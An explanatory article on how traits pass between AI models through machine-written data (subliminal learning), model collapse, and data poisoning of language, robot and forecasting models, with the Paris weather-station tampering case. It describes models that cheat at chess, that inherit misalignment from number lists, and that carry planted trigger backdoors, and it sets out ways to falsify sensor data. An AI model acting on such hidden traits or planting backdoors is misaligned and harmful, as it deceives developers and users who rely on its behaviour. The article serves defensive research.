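Written explanations can be wrong, as when a tenant blames the boiler for a draught. They are also rarely precise enough to replace measurements, since no manual lists how many degrees each kilowatt of heating adds to a particular room. A model trained on both text and sensor readings could learn the direction of an effect from the text and, if the heating varied enough, estimate its size from the readings.

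## Can machine-to-machine data pass traits from one model to another?

Machine-to-machine data can pass traits from one model to another if an AI model wrote the data and a closely related model trains on it. Researchers have used lists of numbers alone to pass on a liking for owls, a tendency to cheat at chess and broadly harmful behaviour. The effect is weak or absent between unrelated models, and there is no reason to expect it from thermometer readings, since no model wrote them.

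### A preference hidden in numbers

Developers often train one model (the student) to imitate the output of another (the teacher), a method called distillation. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines what else the student picks up. In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw away any reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. This student was much more likely than the original to name the owl as its favourite animal. They called the effect subliminal learning.

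Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, in tests with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students of a teacher with no favourite. Both groups trained on numbers, so training on numbers can't explain the difference.

Harmful behaviour also passed through numbers. *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues' 2025 summary of the work, describes how the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's lists. The student trained on the filtered lists still became misaligned. The same happened when the student was trained on the teacher's written reasoning about maths problems, although the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students of well-behaved teachers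 did not become misaligned.

The effect is probably not due to something the filters missed. Language models asked to spot the trait in the data could not reliably find it, and neither could the researchers when they read examples. Changing the student model gave stronger evidence: numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one built on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. If the lists contained a message about owls that any capable model could decode, Qwen2.5 should have picked it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

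The effect is real but varies by model and by trait. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed it in Qwen but found less of it in Google's Gemma and almost none in Ministral, a French model. A Qwen student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for a student of a teacher with no favourite. But students of teachers that favoured dogs, elephants or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

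A student may also pick up the topic without the attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, compared with 42 percent for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8 percent for the original model. But students of a teacher that hated crimson rarely chose it as their favourite colour. It is therefore too early to assume that what passes between models is always a value.

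### Why copying numbers also copies the trait

A network uses the same weights for everything it does, so a change to them that strengthens its preference for owls also slightly changes how it continues a list of numbers. A simple network might have only two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Its answer to a number prompt is a + b, which starts at 2, and its score for "owl" is a + 2b, which starts at 3.

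Suppose training a teacher to favor owls raises a to 1.1 and b to 1.2. Its owl score is then 3.5, and its number has risen from 2 to 2.3. A student that starts from the same original weights trains only on the 2.3. Gradient descent raises both weights to 1.15, because they affect the number equally. The student's owl score becomes 3.45, close to the teacher's, although it never trained on a question about animals.

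The result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of formula. If the answer to the number prompt were a − b, the teacher's number would fall from 0 to −0.1. The student would match it by moving a to 0.95 and b to 1.05, and its owl score would still rise to 3.05. But a student from another family may use its weights differently. If its owl score is a − 2b, learning to answer 2.3 lowers the score by 0.15.

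Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. If the student and teacher started from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on any teacher output, whatever it is about, moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, not away from it.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments do. A real student takes many training steps, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that the later steps keep moving the student towards the teacher. The theorem also applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher had the original weights and an extra instruction.

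In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation for the second case. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that, when added to a model's internal numbers, pushes its behaviour in one direction. They found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector because doing so helps it predict the teacher's lists. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference for cats. The account also explains why the base model matters, since each model represents cats in its own way. When the teacher and student were both built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate at which the student named cats rose from 2.0 to 67.7 percent. In students built on four other sizes of Qwen, the rate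 rose by at most 0.7 percentage points.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a shortcut researchers use to train the student. Hancock's team used the same method to protect a robot model's knowledge. LoRA trains only a small add-on made from two thin grids of numbers. The width of those grids is called the rank, and a higher rank lets training change the model in more ways.

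Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students at many ranks. The table shows the percentage of answers that named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

Each animal's curve rises to a peak somewhere in the middle and then falls. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

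The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One set of students trained on numbers from a model that favored wolves, under a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". They named wolves in 97.9 percent of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 percent under Qwen's usual prompt. In students trained with the usual prompt, switching off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of fragility, but it also means that a safety test with the wrong prompt could miss a trait that the student has.

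The original experiments on GPT-4.1 can't settle the dispute. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and van der Weijden and colleagues report that it no longer offers fine-tuning for those models.

The original paper's small image classifier is better evidence, because it didn't use LoRA. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten outputs, one for each digit, and had three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights trained only on the spare outputs, without pictures of digits, and still learned to classify digits. When Blank and colleagues repeated the test, the student classified more than half of the digits correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. So subliminal learning can't always be an artefact of LoRA. Nief's claim about language models could still be right, though. Blank's team found no effect in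 three language models under full fine-tuning, and their steering-vector account didn't fit the classifier, so subliminal learning may work differently in the classifier and in language models.

Later replies count against the claim for language models too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traces the upside-down U to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Low ranks need a higher learning rate, but Nief's team used the same one for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student.

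That gap seems to support Nief, but Feng's team closed much of it without lowering the rank. A penalty on large weights brought rank-256 students up to about the level of rank-8 ones. Adding more lists also helped if they were new rather than repeats, although full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more of them than rank 2 did. Feng and colleagues suspect that anything that favours simple solutions strengthens the effect. A general liking for cats compactly accounts for thousands of small oddities in the teacher's numbers, while a student with few lists and many free weights can fit the oddities one by one. The team reports each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, so its percentages are close to a maximum.

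Two other teams got the effect with full fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in Pythia-160M, a very small language model. Amjith and colleagues had their student models interpret prompts for an image generator. Given the prompt "My favorite animal," two fully fine-tuned students raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for LoRA students.

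Calling the effect an artefact of LoRA is therefore too strong, though LoRA clearly amplifies it and many of the dramatic figures depend on its use. Developers who train all of a model's weights may still see the effect, because they usually have far more data than these experiments used.

### Logs and messages from AI agents

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) is the closest test on agent logs. The researchers gave a teacher agent a bias towards an unsafe action, then recorded it doing safe tasks that didn't call for that action. After filtering the records for suspicious keywords, they trained a student on the teacher's remaining plans, tool calls and observations. The student inherited the unsafe preference. Keyword filters are fairly weak, so some of the transfer may have come from visible habits in the records.

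A tendency to cheat can also pass through numbers alone. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers steered a teacher model to cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the board. Its students trained on 100,000 lists of numbers and then tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games. The original model tried to cheat in 10.9 percent, and students of non-cheating teachers did so no more often.

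Those students had more information than a log would provide, because at each position they trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A log records only the token the teacher chose. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* also describes a teacher's full probabilities as a richer channel for misalignment. In other experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities did this 23.5 percent of the time with 90,000 lists of numbers. A student trained only on the chosen tokens reached 17.0 percent at best, even with a dataset 50 times larger.

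Strengthening an ability the student already has takes less data. One student was trained on 11,000 ordinary written answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters, without access to the teacher's probabilities. Its own letter-counting score rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent. The content of the training data seems to matter little. Van der Weijden and colleagues got a weaker effect with chess moves, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight more kinds of task.

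Suppose a company uses one language model to manage heating in a thousand office buildings, and the model sets and logs a target temperature for each building every 15 minutes. That produces 96,000 numbers a day, about as many as a typical owl experiment uses. If the company trains the next version by fine-tuning the same base model on these logs, it recreates most of the conditions for subliminal learning. However, the teacher in the experiments can choose numbers freely, while the weather and the tenants largely determine a sensible target temperature. That probably leaves less room for a trait to affect the numbers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

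The same log also contains the thermometer's readings, which depend on the air in the room. A thermometer shares no weights with the student and has no preferences to pass on. The agent's targets do affect the room, so a faint trace of its choices could reach the readings, mixed with the effects of sunshine and open windows. In the two-weight example, the student became more like its teacher because both used the same weights to produce the number. Learning to predict thermometer readings makes the student better at predicting the air temperature, not more like the agent, though such data can mislead a model in other ways.

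A model that starts from new random weights should also be fairly safe, even if its data includes another model's logs. Tang and colleagues tested this by comparing students of biased teachers with matched controls. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name its teacher's animal, and the median rise in probability among those students.

| Student and teacher | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
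|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would rarely have put more than about 5 percent of students above every control, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary, although the earlier work had suggested it was. But the effect between unrelated models is small. Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. Random lists that matched only those frequencies kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, though much less in OLMo, another model family.

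Messages in ordinary language are riskier for unrelated models because they can carry a trait through their meaning. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model's preference for the United Kingdom, for example, can spread through its answers to everyday questions. It can reach students from other model families even after a filter removes every answer that refers to the country. Later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, which people and language models could often identify. Better filters might catch these traces, but they wouldn't help with numbers. A company worried about its heating logs could use them to train a different base model, or inspect the student's weights. Amjith and colleagues' method for inspecting weights ranked the hidden animal or colour among the top ten of 12,688 English words for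 all 30 students they tested, although it requires the original model for comparison.

### Model collapse

Training on model output can also do damage when there is no trait to pass on and the models are unrelated. In what researchers call model collapse, each generation of models learns only from the output of the one before, so rare cases drop out of the data and can't come back.

Suppose one pump log in a thousand shows a cracked valve. A model generates 1,000 logs, the next model learns from those and generates 1,000 more, and so on. Even if each model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, there is a 37 percent chance that the first 1,000 logs include no cracked valve, in which case no later logs will show one either. The chance that cracked valves have vanished is about 73 percent by the fifth generation and 84 percent by the tenth. Real models also make errors,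 which the next model learns as if they were facts.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Nature* in 2024, using a small language model and simpler statistical models. The language model declined much less when they kept a tenth of the original text in each round.

Real data helps most if developers never throw it away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding the new output to everything collected so far. For a simple linear model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model's error is ten times the first's. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the first model's, however long the process continues. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast. However, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024),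 Dohmatob and colleagues showed for a similar class of simple models that if synthetic data remains even a small fixed share of the training set, collecting more data eventually stops helping.

For rare events, the number of fresh records matters more than their share of the data. If 100 of the 1,000 pump logs in each round come from real pumps, a cracked valve appears among those 100 in only about one round in ten. With 5,000 real logs per round, almost every round would include one.

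Synthetic data can come from a program with fixed rules instead of an earlier model. More than half of the training data for Toto, Datadog's forecasting model, is generated this way, so errors in it don't build up from one generation of models to the next. Sensors also have an advantage over the web, because they keep supplying new measurements while the web fills up with AI text. Developers would lose some of that advantage if they filled gaps in sensor records with one model's estimates and trained the next model on the result.

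## How could cheap devices be used to poison training data?

On the evening of April 15, 2026, the temperature reading at a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris, rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes, and the humidity reading dropped sharply. The temperature reading had also jumped by 4 degrees on the evening of April 6. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that each jump produced the station's highest temperature of the day. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, used these readings to settle bets on how warm Paris would get. The bets for the two days totaled about $1.4 million.

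One user bet $119 that the temperature would pass 18 degrees on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports a win of $14,000 on the earlier jump. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments as well as on the data. Weather enthusiasts suggested that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed how it happened.

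Paris cybercrime prosecutors opened an investigation on May 4, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement by the French gambling regulator, ANJ. There seem to be no reports of an arrest or charge so far. In July the regulator ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling, and cited the weather bets as one of its concerns. Polymarket (2026) challenged the block in August.

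If somebody did tamper with the station, they were almost certainly trying to influence the bets, not an AI model. Two short spikes would make little difference to a model trained on decades of weather data. But the case suggests how easily a false measurement could enter a trusted source. Data poisoning, the deliberate placing of false or manipulated examples in training data, could start the same way.

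### Three ways to falsify sensor data

The first way is to change what a real sensor measures. Someone could warm the air around a thermometer, or fasten a smartwatch to a dog, as in the earlier insurance example. The device still measures accurately, but people misinterpret the reading.

The second way is to alter the reading after the sensor has taken it, on its way to the developer or in a database. An attacker can also leave the readings alone and change their labels. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of attack on models that recognise activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors.

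Heating the air around a sensor and editing its readings in a database can leave different traces. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60 to 44 percent. The drop in humidity at the airport is therefore consistent with something having heated the air around the instruments, though a natural gust of warm, dry air would look similar. If someone had changed only the temperature in a database, the recorded humidity would have stayed the same, and the mismatch might have revealed the change.

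The third way is to add many false devices, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 second-hand phones, all running Google Maps, along a nearly empty street. The phones were real, but they made it look as if 99 slow vehicles were on the road, so Google Maps showed a traffic jam. An attacker may not need phones. In 2014 two students at the Technion in Israel wrote a program that posed as many users of the navigation app Waze, which then reported a jam that didn't exist.

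Weckert and the students affected live maps, not training data, but a developer could train a traffic model on the same location reports. The three methods take different amounts of effort. Someone who heats thermometers has to visit each one, while someone who gets into a database may be able to change every reading in it. Someone who makes up fake devices can add as many as the developer will accept.

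### A share of the data or a fixed number of examples

The risk depends on how much false data an attacker needs. Researchers used to describe this amount as a share of the training data. An attack that needs a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent, becomes harder as training sets grow because the attacker has to supply more false data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning a language model depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. Here, the behaviour was writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred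 documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The average poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens, so the share of poisoned data is:

share = number of documents × 1,680 / total training tokens

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents make up 0.00016 percent of the training data. The table compares this fixed number with the number of documents an attacker would have needed under the old assumption of 0.1 percent.

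| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents in 0.1% of the data | Documents that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 250 |

If the number stays fixed, collecting more data no longer protects the developer. It may increase the risk, because a larger collection usually has more sources where someone could insert 250 documents.

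One likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to refuse harmful requests and mixed in poisoned examples that taught it to comply after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

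Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complicated ones might need more examples. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a pretraining backdoor can survive clean post-training in language models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that it was stronger in the larger models.

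It is uncertain whether a fixed number of poisoned records would also be enough for sensor data. Suppose a company trains a health model on data from 10,000 watches. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 percent of the data, they would need 10 watches, or 10,000 if the company expanded to 10 million. But if 250 day-long records were enough, one watch could produce them in a little over eight months, however many watches the company had. Nobody knows whether a day of heart rate data is equivalent to a document. Sensor data may also differ from text because an attacker can easily find a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text, whereas millions of heart traces probably include something close to almost any pattern a heart could produce. Those near matches might weaken a backdoor as the clean data grows.

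### Poisoned robot demonstrations

Robot models learn partly from joint positions and camera images, so they are closer to sensor models than chatbots are. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (July 2026) tested a small vision-language-action model that moves a robot arm. They fine-tuned it on 320 recordings of a person using the arm to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a square. They trained two more versions, one with one poisoned recording added and the other with three. The poisoned recordings were meant to teach the robot to stop working whenever its instructions contained a trigger word.

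| Poisoned recordings | Successful runs without the trigger word | Successful runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% (25 of 90) |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% (6 of 90) |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% (0 of 90) |

With three poisoned recordings, the arm moved to one fixed position and stayed there. With one, it still moved roughly as it should but rarely finished the task. Someone who tested only normal instructions would have noticed nothing wrong with either version.

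In the first row of the table, the trigger word alone cut the success rate of the model with no poisoned data from 50 to 27.8 percent, presumably because the word was unfamiliar. Poisoning therefore accounts only for the further fall to zero. Bühler and Schutera also trained only one model for each row, so some of the difference between zero and one poisoned recording could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the complete failure with three.

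Many robot developers share recordings through public collections. One collection, from the LeRobot project, contained about 22,900 recordings, and Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker would need to contribute about 230 to match the 1 percent in their experiment. That estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of recordings that are poisoned. If it depends on the number instead, as it did for language models, three might be enough, but Bühler and Schutera leave this open.

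### Backdoors in forecasts

Forecasting models can also have backdoors, which a pattern in the sensor readings can trigger. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three forecasting models on road traffic, weather and electricity data. The attacks altered about 3 percent of the time points in 30 percent of the training data's channels (the separate sensors or variables). After a successful attack, ordinary forecasts remain accurate, but when the trigger pattern appears in the latest readings, the forecast shifts towards values the attacker has chosen. For example, a road operator might see a forecast of clear roads just before a jam.

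On the traffic data, the model's average error on clean readings was 17.6. When the most advanced attack was active, its forecasts were off from the attacker's chosen values by 14.2, so they were closer to those values than its normal forecasts were to the actual traffic.

None of these experiments tested large-scale pretraining on sensor data, and no published study seems to have done so. Souly and colleagues poisoned pretraining, but on text. Bühler and Schutera poisoned the fine-tuning of one robot model on one task, and Nguyen and colleagues trained each forecaster on a single dataset. The forecasting attacks also changed a fairly large share of the data, so they reveal little about the smallest amount that would work. Someone could probably plant a backdoor in a large sensor model, since similar networks have learned backdoors from text, robot recordings and time series, but how much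 false data this would take is unknown.

### What each defence can catch

The defences differ in which of the three kinds of falsification they address.

| Defence | Changed surroundings | Altered readings | False devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing neighbours or physical models | Works if honest sensors are close by | Works if the change is large enough | Fails if false devices outnumber honest ones |
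| Limiting each contributor | Reduces the effect of one device | Reduces the effect if the attacker controls few devices | Works only if new identities are expensive |
| Using a median | Resists a minority | Resists a minority | Fails against a majority |
| Signed readings | No protection | Exposes changes made after signing | Excludes invented devices, but not bought ones |
| Provenance records | Help with removal afterwards | Help with removal afterwards | Help to find devices with a common origin |
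| Backdoor detection | Unreliable so far | Unreliable so far | Unreliable so far |

### Comparing sensors with one another

In Paris, comparing the station with its neighbours gave strong evidence of tampering. NPR reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area with the same spike. Weather centres make similar comparisons when they prepare the reanalysis data that forecasting models train on. But a sudden local change can be real, so if a developer deletes every reading that differs from nearby readings, a model may never learn what a small storm or a fire looks like.

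A physical model can help where there are few nearby sensors. For example, it can flag a room that warms faster than its heater could warm it. It works less well when someone has changed the surroundings, because all the instruments in the same spot may agree. At the airport, a check that compared only temperature with humidity might have passed the readings, since hotter air with the same moisture has a lower relative humidity.

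Forecasting models might also serve as a check where no physical model is available. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) investigates whether TimesFM, Google's forecasting model, could act as a second attack detector for industrial systems, including against attacks designed to evade a detector based on a physical model. However, the version used in the paper forecasts each sensor separately, so it couldn't detect that two sensors' readings had stopped agreeing.

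Pretrained forecasters may also be easy to mislead when the recent readings they rely on are false. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasting models on data with faults that changed its structure, such as its usual cycles or the way channels move together. TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error on clean data, at 0.516, but its average error rose to 163 on faulty data. The three pretrained models in the test, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, had the three highest errors on the faulty data. The paper tested finished models on faulty input, not the effects of poisoned training, but its results are a reason for caution about using such a model as a guard.

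### How a median resists false sensors

When several sensors measure the same thing, a developer can combine their readings with a median (the middle value) instead of a mean. Suppose five genuine thermometers in a neighbourhood read 16.7, 16.8, 16.9, 17.0 and 17.1 degrees, and an attacker adds fake ones that all read 22.

| False thermometers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 17.0 |
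| 4 | 19.2 | 17.1 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 22.0 |

With four false thermometers, the mean is more than two degrees too high, but the median is still 17.1, a value that an honest thermometer reported. It would stay there even if the false ones reported 500 degrees. With six, the false thermometers are in the majority, and the median is the value the attacker chose, which is less accurate than the mean. A median is therefore a good defence only if the developer can stop one person from supplying most of the devices.

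It also requires sensors that measure the same thing. A hundred thermometers in a district should roughly agree, but a hundred watches each measure a different person's heart rate. The median wouldn't reveal which traces were false, and a model trained only on medians would learn very little about individuals.

Developers can sometimes apply a median to what a model learns instead. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. Mithsara and colleagues point out that federated learning doesn't prevent poisoning, because malicious participants can send harmful changes. Taking the median of the changes would limit the effect of a few such participants. But it could also discard most of what the model would learn from people with an unusual heart condition, because the changes from their devices will also differ from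 everyone else's.

### Limits on each contributor

A developer can also cap how much data it accepts from each source. Suppose, for illustration, that a backdoor needs 250 day-long records. Without a cap, one watch could supply them all. If the developer accepts at most 10 records from each watch, the attacker needs 25 watches, which would cost $1,000 at $40 each.

That might deter a prankster, but probably not someone who expects to make $20,000 from a bet. And if anyone can register a watch without owning one, software could create the 25 accounts for almost nothing. The cap therefore needs some proof that each device exists, and preferably that different people own them. It also makes honest users' data less useful, because 10 days from each person can't teach a model how someone's health changes over a year.

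### What a signature proves

Signed readings are one way to prove that a device exists. The manufacturer stores a secret number called a private key in each device. For every reading, the device uses the key to calculate a signature from the temperature, the time and its own identity. The developer checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but can't create them. If someone changes 16.9 degrees to 21.9 on the way to the database, the signature no longer matches. A program that invents a thousand thermometers would need a thousand accepted keys to produce valid signatures for them.

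A signature on a reading can be valid even if somebody disturbed the sensor's surroundings. If somebody heated the air at the airport, the thermometer did measure 21.9 degrees, and a signature on that reading would have been valid. The same applies to Weckert's handcart. Each of the 99 phones was genuine and could have signed its true location, so an attacker who can afford such devices can get valid signatures too.

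Signatures also depend on the key staying secret. Someone who owns a device can take it apart and may be able to copy the key, then sign whatever they like. Special chips make copying harder, but they add to the price, which matters for a sensor that costs a few dollars. Signing doesn't protect against software on the device that changes a reading before it is signed.

### Records that make removal possible

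A provenance record lists which device recorded each piece of data, when and where it did so, what software the device was running, and what anyone did to the data afterwards. It lets the developer find false data later, though it doesn't stop that data from entering a collection. After the Paris case, for example, a developer with good records could remove the airport's readings for the two evenings and keep the rest. If the collection contained only unlabelled temperature curves, the developer might have to either keep the false readings or discard everything from the region.

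Records can also expose fake devices that look normal individually. For example, if one account registered a hundred watches in the same afternoon, they deserve a closer look even if every heart trace seems normal.

This information is much harder to reconstruct from a finished model. When Li and colleagues tested their *TSFMAudit* method on six forecasting models and 187 datasets, it gave a stronger signal than the other methods they tried, but they still call the task challenging. Even with perfect records, removing a reading from the dataset doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the model, or at least test it for a backdoor.

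### Looking for the backdoor itself

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 backdoor defences from other kinds of models and found that most did little for forecasters. To compare the ten that act on the training data, the training process or the trained model, they used a rating that rewards a defence for disrupting the attack and penalises it for making ordinary forecasts worse:

rating = ½ × (1 + A − C)

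A = 1 − (distance from the attacker's target before the defence / distance after)

C = 1 − (error on clean data before the defence / error after)

Negative values of A and C count as zero, so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Six of the ten scored between 0.49 and 0.54 against the most advanced attack on the traffic data. The other four reached 0.59 to 0.64, but all four needed some data the developer already knew to be clean. The remaining three defences, which try to spot a trigger while the model is in use, performed close to chance or worse on all three datasets, with AUCs between 0.39 and 0.55.

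The defences failed partly because the attacks changed only some of the channels. If 30 of 100 traffic sensors carry the planted pattern, a check that scores the whole record relies mostly on data from the other 70. Other defences look for examples that the model learns unusually quickly, but the forecasting models soon learned poisoned and clean examples about equally well. Training examples also overlap in time, so clean ones often contained part of a poisoned stretch.

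Nguyen and colleagues' method, TimeGuard, judges each channel separately. It starts training on the channels and moments that look most reliable, then gradually adds others. It increased the distance from the attacker's target from 14.2 to 39.3, while the error on clean data rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. This gives an A of 0.64, a C of 0.02 and a rating of 0.81. This is a clear improvement, and TimeGuard doesn't need any data known to be clean. But Nguyen and colleagues tested their own method, and the attacks may not have been designed to get past it.

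Other methods inspect the data before training. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) train simple classifiers on an existing model's representations to recognise poisoned images in automatically collected datasets. They suggest adding detectors as new attacks appear, which means an attack nobody has studied might get through. Mithsara and colleagues ask language models to find and repair poisoned motion data. In their earlier work, which included no examples in the prompt, the models were better at finding poisoned data than at repairing it.

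Several of the better forecasting defences rely on clean data, so a developer with a large collection from cheap devices might also keep a smaller one from sensors that its staff own, inspect and guard. Anyone who gained physical access to those sensors could still tamper with them. Météo-France's thermometer was an official instrument at the country's largest airport, and somebody may have heated it twice in nine days.
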